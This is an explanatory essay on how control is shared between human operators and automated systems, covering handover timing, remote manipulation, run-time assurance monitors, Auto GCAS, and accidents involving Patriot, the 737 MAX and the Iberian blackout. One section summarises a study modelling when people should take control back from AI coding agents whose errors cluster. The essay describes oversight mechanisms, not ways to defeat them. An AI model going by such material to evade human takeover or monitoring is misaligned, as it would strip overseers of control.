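Designers also have to decide whether the person or the system starts a change of control. William Rouse, an engineer who worked on adaptive cockpits, observed that people need help most when they can least spare the attention to ask for it. Anyone with time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without one. The experiments Inagaki reviews give this some support. People managed resources more efficiently if they decided when to switch the automation on, but letting the computer decide seemed to work better when workload rose suddenly. Tired people were less likely to switch the automation on when they were supposed to. In an experiment that switched control back and forth every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, very frequent changes disrupted performance.

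### Taking back control when errors cluster

A take-off decision is over in seconds, but a machine that works for hours may need a person to take control and return it several times. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software. They assume that errors come in clusters. An agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, then misread the result of that edit as well. In their model,

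current error rate = background rate + what remains of the effect of each past error

The effect of each error fades with time. In recordings of coding sessions, a model that used the history of errors predicted later errors better than a model without it. Yan and colleagues describe this test as exploratory, and it covered only 52 errors in 78 sessions.

Yan and colleagues then simulated a project in which either a person or the AI is in charge. A controller chooses how carefully the person checks the AI's work and how urgently to hand over control. It loses points for the person's time, for unstable results and for each handover. They trained the controller by trial and error. Starting with the AI in charge, it scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 if the AI stayed in charge throughout. Starting with the person in charge, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 if the person stayed in charge throughout.

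The best division of control depended heavily on the assumptions. The person was in charge 0.9% of the time when each past error had half the standard effect on later ones, 46% with the standard effect, and 74% with one and a half times that effect. Raising the fixed penalty for human control from three quarters of its standard value to five quarters cut the person's share from 76% to 14%. A higher penalty for each handover made control more likely to stay with whichever side had it at the start, which is a reason to choose the starting arrangement carefully.

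The policy looks good partly because Yan and colleagues assume the controller detects every error as it happens. They acknowledge that slower detection could let errors accumulate before anyone takes over, and could make continuous supervision more valuable. Leaving out detection delay is a serious omission because noticing a failure often takes up much of the time available to respond. They also assume that checking stops errors from spreading. The controller sets only the likelihood of a handover at each moment, so a system that followed the policy would still need a separate emergency stop.

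### Costs that nobody can price

To calculate an expected cost, engineers have to measure every outcome in the same unit. In the alarm example, the unit could be the price of damaged equipment. If the possible errors are firing a missile at an airliner and losing a ship because nobody fired, engineers have to decide how many passengers' deaths count as much as one sailor's. That is a moral decision, and an engineer who writes it into a program makes it before anyone knows the circumstances.

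Other arguments for human control rest on performance. Hancock concluded from his experiment with twelve pilots that the pilot should keep control of the final release of weapons, because pilots performed better overall when they did. Better software could reverse that result. The moral argument would still hold even if the machine were more accurate, because it is about who may decide to kill someone, and a person can refuse to fire for reasons that nobody thought to program.

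Responsibility is another reason to give the person authority. When a decision harms someone, the victims and the courts want to know who made it and why. A person can explain the decision and accept punishment for it, but a machine can't do either in a way that would satisfy them. Lawmakers have often assumed that the responsible person is the operator. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic required drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki and Sheridan observed that if the human must always be in control, even automatic emergency braking isn't allowed.

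They reply that authority and responsibility have to match what a person can do. They argue that it may be unwise to blame operators who had almost no time to act just because they formally had full authority. A pilot who must decide within one second near V1 is in that position. Leaving the decision with the pilot gives investigators someone to blame, but it doesn't mean the decision is made more carefully.

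The argument from responsibility is strongest when the operator has time to understand the situation and could reasonably choose either way, as with many decisions to use force or to evacuate a town. It is weak when the decision has to happen in a tenth of a second. Responsibility then lies with the people who had months to decide what the machine could do by itself.

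## How is freedom of decision given to the system in practice?

Engineers faced this problem early, when they planned to operate machines on the Moon from the Earth. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way, so an operator sees the result of moving a control at least 2.6 seconds later. Adding 0.18 seconds for the operator's delay and keeping the usual 45-degree phase margin limits the crossover frequency to about 0.28 radians per second, or one cycle every 22 seconds. An operator who tried to correct errors much faster than that would make them grow.

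### Move and wait

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had people grasp a small block with a remote-controlled hand, under delays of up to 3.2 seconds. Ferrell later tested more complex tasks. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reports that most operators settled, without instruction, on making one movement at a time and waiting to see its result before making the next.

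They sent no corrections while they waited, so late corrections couldn't build up into an oscillation. The delay only cost them time:

completion time ≈ time without delay + number of waits × delay

(This leaves out the fraction of a second an operator needs to react after each wait.) The number of waits depends mainly on the task, so Ferrell could predict completion times accurately from trials with no delay. A task that takes 10 seconds and needs six waits would take 16 seconds with a one-second delay and 29 seconds with a 3.2-second delay. On Mars, with a signal round trip of 20 minutes, it would take about two hours.

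People can move a long way between waits when crossing open space, but only a little when fitting one part into another. In later tests with a 3.5-second delay, the most precise steps of each task slowed down the most.

The method also works only if the block stays still. With a 3.2-second delay, an error that doubles every second will be about nine times as large by the time the operator sees it.

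### Sending goals instead of movements

In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed in *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* that the operator send a goal, such as "pick up the block", and that a computer beside the remote hand work out the movements. The computer corrects the movements using its own sensors, so the fast loop no longer includes the radio link. The operator then waits once per goal instead of once per movement. The task with six waits would take about 13 seconds with the 3.2-second delay, and the task on Mars would take about 20 minutes.

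Early simulations gave the remote machine routines such as "grasp and lift" and "lower and release", which the operator could use or ignore. Operators did about as well when they saw the scene only intermittently, so one camera link might have served several machines. In a later design called teleprogramming, the operator works on a simulated copy of the scene that responds at once, while the real robot carries out the same commands a few seconds later. If the robot hits an error, it sends back its data and the simulation returns to the point of the error.

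An operator who gives a remote robot a goal, such as picking up an object, waits less often than one who directs each movement, but finds out about mistakes later. If the hand closes on nothing, the remote computer has to detect the empty grip and stop, because the operator can't intervene for several seconds. A larger goal, such as "clear the table", further reduces the number of waits, but it leaves more decisions to the machine and gives an undetected mistake more time to affect later steps.

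### Layers sorted by speed

The same arrangement works without a radio link, and it can have more than two levels. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe four layers in an unmanned aircraft, each with its own safety check:

| Layer | What it decides | What its safety check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mission planning | Which tasks the aircraft takes on | Whether the tasks are safe |
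| Flight management | The waypoints along the route | Whether the waypoints are safe |
| Guidance | The commands needed to follow the waypoints | Whether the commands are safe |
| Inner control loop | The movements of the control surfaces | Whether the aircraft stays stable |

In a layered system, each layer sets targets for the one below, and the fastest loop is at the bottom. A person normally works at the top, where decisions can take minutes.

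Each layer treats the one below as if it obeyed immediately, which is nearly true only if the lower layer is much faster. Suppose a drone has to climb 10 metres. The upper layer orders a climbing speed equal to the remaining height divided by 10 seconds, so it starts by ordering 1 metre per second and orders less as the drone approaches its target. The lower layer adjusts the motors, and the drone's actual speed follows

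response time × rate of change of speed = ordered speed − actual speed

| Response time of the lower layer | How far the drone overshoots |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 0 |
| 2.5 s | 0 |
| 10 s | 1.6 m |
| 40 s | 4.4 m |

If the lower layer is slow, the drone is still following old commands to climb when it reaches the right height, so it overshoots. In this example, overshoot begins when the lower layer is less than four times as fast as the upper one. Real layers also have delays, so engineers often aim to make the lower layer five to ten times as fast.

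The same applies to the operator at the top. Even with a fast lower layer, this drone takes about 30 seconds to settle at a new height. An operator who changes the target every five seconds will be responding to the effects of earlier orders, and would do better to make one change and wait for the drone to settle before making another.

The upper control layers react too slowly to correct a failure in the fastest layer. A flaw in a newly designed autopilot caused a prototype military drone to crash in April 2026, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. If engineers can't be sure that a fast controller will work correctly, they need a second one that is just as fast.

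### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which lets a complex controller run a machine as long as its commands are safe. A monitor checks the commands, and a switch hands control to a simple backup controller when the machine reaches a computed safety boundary. Engineers now call this and similar methods run-time assurance. The complex controller can be a neural network or a human pilot, because the monitor works the same way however the commands are chosen.

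The boundary has to be stricter than the rule it protects. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it is about to, whatever anyone does. It is safe only if it can still stop:

v² / (2a) ≤ d

Here v is the car's speed, a is the deceleration it can achieve, and d is its distance to the wall. These are its operating limits. They depend on the brakes as well as the wall, so a car with better brakes may go closer at the same speed.

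Suppose the car is moving at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 75 metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the complex controller wants to keep going at the same speed:

1. At 80 metres from the wall, the command would bring the car to 77 metres. It could still stop from there, so the monitor lets the command through.
2. At 77 metres, the same command would bring it to 74 metres, where it could no longer stop. The monitor rejects the command.
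3. The backup controller brakes from 77 metres, and the car stops 2 metres from the wall.

The monitor tests the position the command would lead to, because once the car is at 74 metres, the backup can't save it. For more complicated machines, the monitor simulates the whole recovery from that position.

Engineers then have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, but not the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can also update the complex controller without repeating the proof. In some versions the backup doesn't need a proof either, because the monitor keeps the last recovery path it found safe and can use that if the backup fails to find a new one. Hobbs and colleagues advise against this arrangement if a simple controller could do the job by itself, since every added part can fail.

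A hard switch between the main controller and the backup can flick back and forth at the boundary, which wears out the machinery and makes the ride unpleasant. To prevent this, designers can have the backup keep control until the system meets a separate release condition. They can also use a filter that changes each command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe, which intervenes more smoothly but takes more computing.

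### Somewhere safe to end up

The recovery must end in a state the machine can maintain. A car or a vertical-landing drone can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so its safe fallback may be to circle in clear air. A spacecraft may move to an orbit that doesn't cross anyone else's.

Some light aircraft can now land themselves. According to AIN (2026), an aviation magazine, a King Air turboprop lost cabin pressure over Colorado on 20 December 2025, and its Garmin Autoland system switched itself on when the pressure fell below a safe level. The two pilots, who were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, chose to leave it on, and it landed the aircraft. This was its first use in a real emergency, and about 1,700 aircraft have it, according to RTTNews' *Garmin Autoland makes first real world emergency landing after in flight crisis*. During the flight, the system automatically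 radioed controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, although it had measured the cabin pressure and not the pilots' condition.

A machine can also stay safe at every moment but fail at its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters mostly check for collisions and similar local dangers, and don't check whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints with the time or fuel it has left. A delivery robot that makes repeated safe stops, for example, may run out of power before it gets home.

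### Consent, veto or report

At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the system acts only if the operator consents; at level 6, it acts unless the operator vetoes; and at level 7, it acts first and then reports. These are three ways to share authority within a system's operating limits, and the differences between them show mainly when the operator doesn't have time to read everything.

Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to judge each action. Judging 100 actions an hour takes 56% of the operator's time. Judging 200 an hour would take 111%, so the operator couldn't keep up.

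| Arrangement | What happens when the operator falls behind | Where it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Actions wait in a queue and the system slows down | Waiting is safe and the action is hard to undo |
| Veto | Actions go ahead without anyone having read them | Waiting too long is dangerous, but a person has time for a check |
| Report | The operator discovers mistakes late | The operator can undo the action, or there is no time for a check |

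If a system needs the operator's consent to act, people notice when the operator doesn't respond, because work stops. With a veto, however, a lapse in supervision can go unnoticed, because the action goes ahead whether the operator approved of it or never saw it. Recording whether the operator opened the request helps distinguish these cases.

The time allowed for a veto has to be longer than the operator's response time and shorter than the time budget. If operators vetoed as quickly as the drivers in the earlier calculation took over their cars, a 5.3-second window would be too short for one in twenty of them. If harm would follow within 4 seconds, any window short enough to prevent it would be too short for those slow operators. The designer then has to decide whether the system should act at once or not at all by comparing the consequences of each, as in the previous section.

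One machine can have different rules for different actions. A survey drone might change its height and report it, take a new route if the operator doesn't object within a minute, and ask before it leaves its assigned area. This makes better use of the operator's time than applying one rule to every action.

### An aircraft that takes over from its pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a run-time assurance system in which the complex controller is the pilot. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that 34 Air Force F-16 fighters flew into the ground under control between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. In such crashes the aircraft works, but the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else.

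The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path would hit the ground, allowing for a margin, the computer flies the manoeuvre. It gives control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. According to NASA, the system warns the pilot first and locks the pilot's controls only if the pilot doesn't respond.

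In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him to recover as the F-16 passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At that rate of descent, the three calls took about four seconds. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student could not act on the displays, cockpit warnings or radio calls while unconscious, even though the information they gave was correct.

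#### Why it waits

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them up would spoil their missions. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them unprotected.

In 1995, researchers had pilots dive at the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The pilots rated the timing and their own anxiety. The designers used these ratings to choose a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still clear the ground. Alert pilots would already have pulled up by then, so the system rarely interrupts them.

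By a rough calculation, an aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second loses about 470 metres of height during a 5 g pull, not counting the time needed to roll and start the pull. Starting the pull 1.5 seconds earlier adds 265 metres, so the computer takes over at about 730 metres. A pilot who needed five seconds to respond to a warning would have to hear it at about 1,350 metres. Many of those warnings would come during dives the pilot was about to end anyway.

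#### What the pilot can still do

The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre, start it manually or turn the system off. A setting for low flying uses smaller margins and gives less protection. The system doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when equipment it depends on has failed. Without that last restriction, a faulty navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

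Pilots resisted at first because they didn't want to give up control, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government employees. The system made its first save within weeks of installation, and many pilots changed their minds. The manoeuvre also matched their training, so they could predict what the aircraft would do.

#### The record

The system activated automatically 1,670 times on 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The latest official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind.

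Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. In cases that Popular Science reported, the Air Force Safety Center concluded that the pilots' own actions would have come too late. That conclusion seems beyond doubt for the unconscious student, and the flight data should make it fairly reliable for the others. The count of saves leaves out needless activations, so it measures only the system's benefit.

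Other air forces and services evidently find the system convincing. Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy will begin fitting it to its F/A-18 fighters. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported in December 2026 that Lockheed Martin will supply Israel's F-16s with a system that can take control to prevent a crash.

Airlines have achieved something similar while leaving the pilot in charge. NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association, credits terrain warnings with a 98% fall in airline crashes of this kind over two decades, though better navigation and training probably account for some of that. Warnings can't help a fighter pilot who has passed out, but they work well in airliners. Airliners rarely have a reason to fly near mountains, so a warning can come early without becoming a nuisance, and two pilots are there to hear it.

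### Situations nobody foresaw

The main objection to all these designs is that engineers set the limits in advance, for the situations they can imagine. In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) point out that an autonomous system works only within certain limits, "whether or not these limits are known in advance". Outside those limits, someone has to step in, probably at short notice and in the most complicated circumstances.

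Engineers reply that they can describe the danger without foreseeing its cause. Auto GCAS doesn't need to detect why an aircraft is about to hit the ground, so the same rule covers a blackout, a distraction and a cause nobody has thought of. This is a good reply when the harm is easy to define, as a collision is, but it is much weaker for a system whose possible harms nobody can list.

The calculation also relies on the engineers' model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees no longer hold if the real machine differs significantly from it. If the car in the earlier example met ice and could brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared, it would still start braking 77 metres from the wall and hit it at 26 metres per second.

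Engineers can allow for uncertainty by assuming the weakest braking they consider possible. On a wet road, with braking of 3 metres per second squared, the car would have to start braking 150 metres from the wall instead of 75. Unless it could measure the road's grip, it would also brake that early on dry days. Larger margins allow for more unexpected conditions but interrupt more journeys, and any margin still depends on someone's estimate of the worst case.

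Limits can also conflict. An aircraft might be about to hit the ground and enter a forbidden zone, and the turn that avoids one may lead into the other. One experimental system deals with the most serious threat first, as a pilot would, so it may enter the forbidden zone to avoid hitting the ground. Designers can instead build one system that accounts for every limit together, which finds better manoeuvres but costs much more and takes longer to develop.

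On the road, a planned handover solves some of the remaining problems, since the car can pull over if the driver isn't ready. Frizell and Weir doubt that this would work on a highly automated warship, where battle damage may push the system past its limits without notice and the crew may be out of practice. The ship also can't stop safely during a battle. They advise designers to avoid, where possible, relying on the crew to take over in those conditions.

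## What has gone wrong when the system decided, and when it waited for a person?

Accident investigators find out which of the designers' estimates were wrong. They have examined three cases closely enough to compare: the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. The important questions in each case are how fast the situation developed, what the operators could see, who had authority, and whether dividing authority differently would have worked better.

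### A Tornado taken for a missile

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot crews fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, stopping eight and probably the ninth. American batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

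The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which established this sequence:

1. Before the flight, ground crew tested the aircraft's identification transponder, which answers a coded radio query from friendly forces. It worked.
2. The transponder later failed, probably because it lost power, and no warning appeared in the cockpit.
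3. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the battery's screen showed one coming straight at the crew.
4. The crew queried the track and got no reply.
5. They fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who investigated the shootdowns for the US Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may be measured from different moments, but the difference matters because the inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it. The crew could have waited for that if they had a minute, but probably not if they had less than 10 seconds.

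The crew had the authority to hold fire but little basis for doing so. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification check that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

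### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their ship from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official findings. One battery reported an incoming missile, and the command centre labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery itself. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident".

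According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, killing an F/A-18 pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Under the standby arrangement, bringing a launcher to ready was enough to make it fire, and the officer either didn't know that or forgot it under pressure.

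According to the official summary, the operators mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch. But Hawley attributes the track to radar interference and believes there was nothing there. The Patriot interceptor has its own seeker, which searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. If he is right, the second battery's report added little evidence, because the same interference could have misled both batteries.

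### Thousands of friendly flights for every missile

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, or more than 4,500 for each of the nine ballistic missiles. Patriot mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. Because real targets were so rare, those two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 American engagements. To hit only one friendly aircraft for every hundred missiles, Patriot could have made no more than one such mistake in about 450,000 flights.

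The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic system suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions. It recommended giving operators more control, fixing the identification equipment, and improving communication between air-defence systems.

### Hawley's explanation

Hawley blames the Army's preparation more than the crews. He had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and learned from one of its engineers that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft could be mistaken for targets. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on that mode, while cutting training and using less experienced crews.

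In his 2007 report, Hawley calls the underlying fault "undisciplined automation". The designers left the crew whatever tasks the computer couldn't handle, as in the practice Bainbridge criticised, and had hardly studied what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information didn't reach the training courses. Crews practised set drills and learned to trust the system. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills crews needed to track other air traffic.

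Hawley argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its formal rules. The crew that shot down the Tornado fits this description. They decided to fire, but everything they knew about the target came from the computer and the failed identification check.

Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in 1992, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The evidence on how to fix the problem is weaker. In a 2006 test of upgraded software, mistakes like those of 2003 were still frequent. The crews in that test hadn't met their training goals, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from bad training and how much from bad software.

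By 2017, the Army was teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, though Hawley thought the courses were still too short. He had become less hopeful about training, and wrote that it may be too much to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, the crew's role has to change as well as its training.

The Air Force tried one such change after the second shootdown, requiring its own approval for every launch, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

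A compromise would be to let the computer fire at ballistic missiles but require consent for anything that might be an aircraft. Hawley accepts that defending against a mass missile attack needs a high degree of automation. But the computer's own classification would determine whether it needed consent, and in the F/A-18 case it had classified the track as a ballistic missile. The rule would therefore need an independent check, such as whether the track is in a known safe corridor for returning aircraft.

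### Three seconds in the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS could activate when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and as first delivered, it needed a steep reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

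Boeing assumed that a crew could deal correctly with a malfunction within three seconds, according to Indonesian investigators' findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes Boeing's simulator tests, which moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but didn't simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots had none of the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", the second-lowest of four levels of severity.

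The NTSB took the following details of the two crashes from the preliminary accident reports:

| | Lion Air, October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two angle sensors | About 20° | About 59° |
| First automatic nose-down movement | Lasted 10 s | Lasted 9 s |
| Pilots began to move the stabiliser back | After the movement ended | About 12 s after it began |
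| Next automatic movement | About 5 s after the pilots' correction | About 5 s after the pilots' correction |
| What followed | More than 20 movements in 6 minutes, the last few only partly corrected | The crew cut off the stabiliser's motor, but it was on again about 32 s before impact |
| People killed | 189 | 157 |

In both aircraft, at least 10 seconds passed before the pilots began to reverse the stabiliser, more than three times the assumed response time. The table doesn't show whether they pulled back on the control column sooner. Pulling can hold the nose up for a while, but the pilot has to keep pulling until someone moves the stabiliser back.

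The three-second assumption also treated the malfunction as a single event. The Lion Air pilots faced a new movement about every 18 seconds for six minutes. If a pilot fully corrects each movement 95% of the time, the chance of correcting all 20 is 36%. One lapse isn't necessarily fatal, but each makes the aircraft harder to control when the next movement comes.

As at Three Mile Island, a single fault set off several alarms. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the captain's instruments showed a different speed and altitude from the first officer's. None of these warnings indicated that software was moving the stabiliser because of a bad sensor. The pilots could see the stabiliser's control wheel turning and feel the extra force on the column, but they had to pick those signs out from among the alarms.

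The pilots also had only weak means of overriding MCAS. The switches on the control wheel stopped it only briefly. Another pair of switches stopped it for good by disconnecting the stabiliser motor, but this also removed the pilots' own electric control of the stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew used this second pair while the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column. When the motor came back on, the pilots made two brief nose-up corrections. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft pitched down.

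A different crew had saved the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight, with the same sensor fault. After the system had moved the stabiliser several times, the captain disconnected the stabiliser's motor. He reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. People could therefore recover the aircraft, but the three crews each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

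Relying on pilots to react faster would have been unreliable. The aircraft carried two angle sensors, and a computer could have compared them and switched MCAS off when they disagreed. The Air Force's ground-collision system already follows this principle and does not intervene when equipment it depends on has failed. The pilots would have lost MCAS's help, which mattered only at unusually steep angles. The Indonesian investigators also identified the dependence on one sensor as a weakness, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

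Better software design wouldn't have removed every cause. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the Indonesian investigation listed nine contributing factors. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every warning a fault might set off when they estimate how pilots will respond. It also wanted displays that show pilots which action to take first, and noted that an Air France crew had faced similarly confusing messages before a crash in 2009.

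### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. An expert panel investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and published its final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's summary of the findings, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, oscillations, weak voltage control and the sudden disconnection of generators combined to push the voltage up until the system collapsed.

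Grid voltage depends largely on reactive power, which sustains electric and magnetic fields but delivers no energy to customers. Lightly loaded power lines supply reactive power and raise the voltage. Generators and large coils called reactors can absorb it and lower the voltage.

Control-room staff manage voltage by connecting reactors, switching lines or changing how much power flows to neighbouring countries. These measures can take minutes, because someone has to notice the problem, choose a remedy and often coordinate with another control room. A generator's automatic voltage regulator responds in about a second. Protective relays also act quickly, disconnecting a generator if the voltage threatens to damage it.

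The sequence on the day shows how little time the slower measures had:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:07 | Power and voltage oscillate |
| 12:19–12:22 | They oscillate again, and staff reduce exports and connect lines to calm them |
| 12:32:57 | The first large loss of generation occurs in southern Spain |
| Next 20 s | Roughly 2 gigawatts of generation disconnect as the voltage climbs |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
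| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese systems collapse |

Staff had half an hour of warning and responded by reducing exports and connecting lines. This helped with the problem they could see, but it also left each line more lightly loaded. That tended to raise the voltage, which used up some of the margin for the next problem.

The collapse came only 27 seconds after the first large loss. When a generator that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises further, and other relays disconnect more generators. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* gives 90 seconds, presumably counting from when the voltage began to climb. Either way, an operator would have had very little time to diagnose the problem and connect enough reactors across southern Spain.

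According to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, the panel identified ineffective voltage control as the key problem. It also found that much more inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in speed, wouldn't have kept the system synchronised. Many wind and solar plants kept a fixed ratio between reactive and real power, so they didn't adjust as the voltage rose. Making more plants adjust automatically would control the voltage at the right speed.

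Digital Substation reports that the panel also wants automatic detection of oscillations, with more instruments to measure them. Investigators could not fully reconstruct the earlier oscillations because the existing instruments were too sparse. Enlit, another trade publication, reports that most of the recommendations concern voltage control. ENTSO-E's summary also recommends better monitoring and data exchange, and describes the proposed solutions as ready to deploy.

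With automatic detection, staff would learn of an oscillation sooner, but detection alone wouldn't lower the voltage. Generators and other grid equipment have to make the fast correction. Staff would still decide, hours or minutes ahead, how much voltage control to keep in reserve.

### Fast mistakes and slow corrections

The shootdowns, the crashes and the blackout called for different changes in authority:

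| Case | Time available | Who could act | What might have worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Under 10 s to about 1 minute | The crew, relying on the computer's classification | Narrower criteria and a short wait |
| F/A-18 | Probably seconds | The computer, once a launcher was ready | A separate order to fire |
| 737 MAX | Seconds for each movement, repeated for minutes | The software, with a temporary veto for the pilots | Automatic shutdown when the sensors disagreed |
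| Blackout | Half an hour of warning, then 27 s | Control-room staff at first, then mainly automatic equipment | More automatic voltage control, with reserves that staff arrange in advance |

In the 737 MAX, the software acted quickly on bad information, and the pilots had to keep reversing what it did. In Spain, staff had many accurate readings, but the measures they took were too slow to help in the final minute and may have made things worse.

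Automatic actions have also gone wrong when they were fast and based on accurate readings. A relay that disconnects a generator at high voltage may measure the voltage correctly and protect that generator while making the situation worse for all the others. Designers therefore have to consider what happens when many machines take the same action at once.

Giving a person the final decision doesn't prevent mistaken shootdowns if that person lacks good information. In December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets over the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting one and missing the other. Investigators found that the ship's commanding officer had "low situational awareness" and that his team couldn't help him regain it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

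### The accidents that didn't happen

These cases are well known because they ended badly, so they don't show how often people or machines fail. Suppose operators stop 50 dangerous automatic actions in a year and miss two. Investigators will write long reports about the two and perhaps nothing about the 50. The same is true of a machine that corrects 50 human errors and makes two of its own.

The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot radars had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft in 2003. Hawley mentions reports of close calls in 1991, but they were anecdotal. The two shootdowns don't show how many false tracks the computer and the crews each dismissed. Without those counts, nobody can calculate whether more human control would have saved more aircraft than it lost to missiles.

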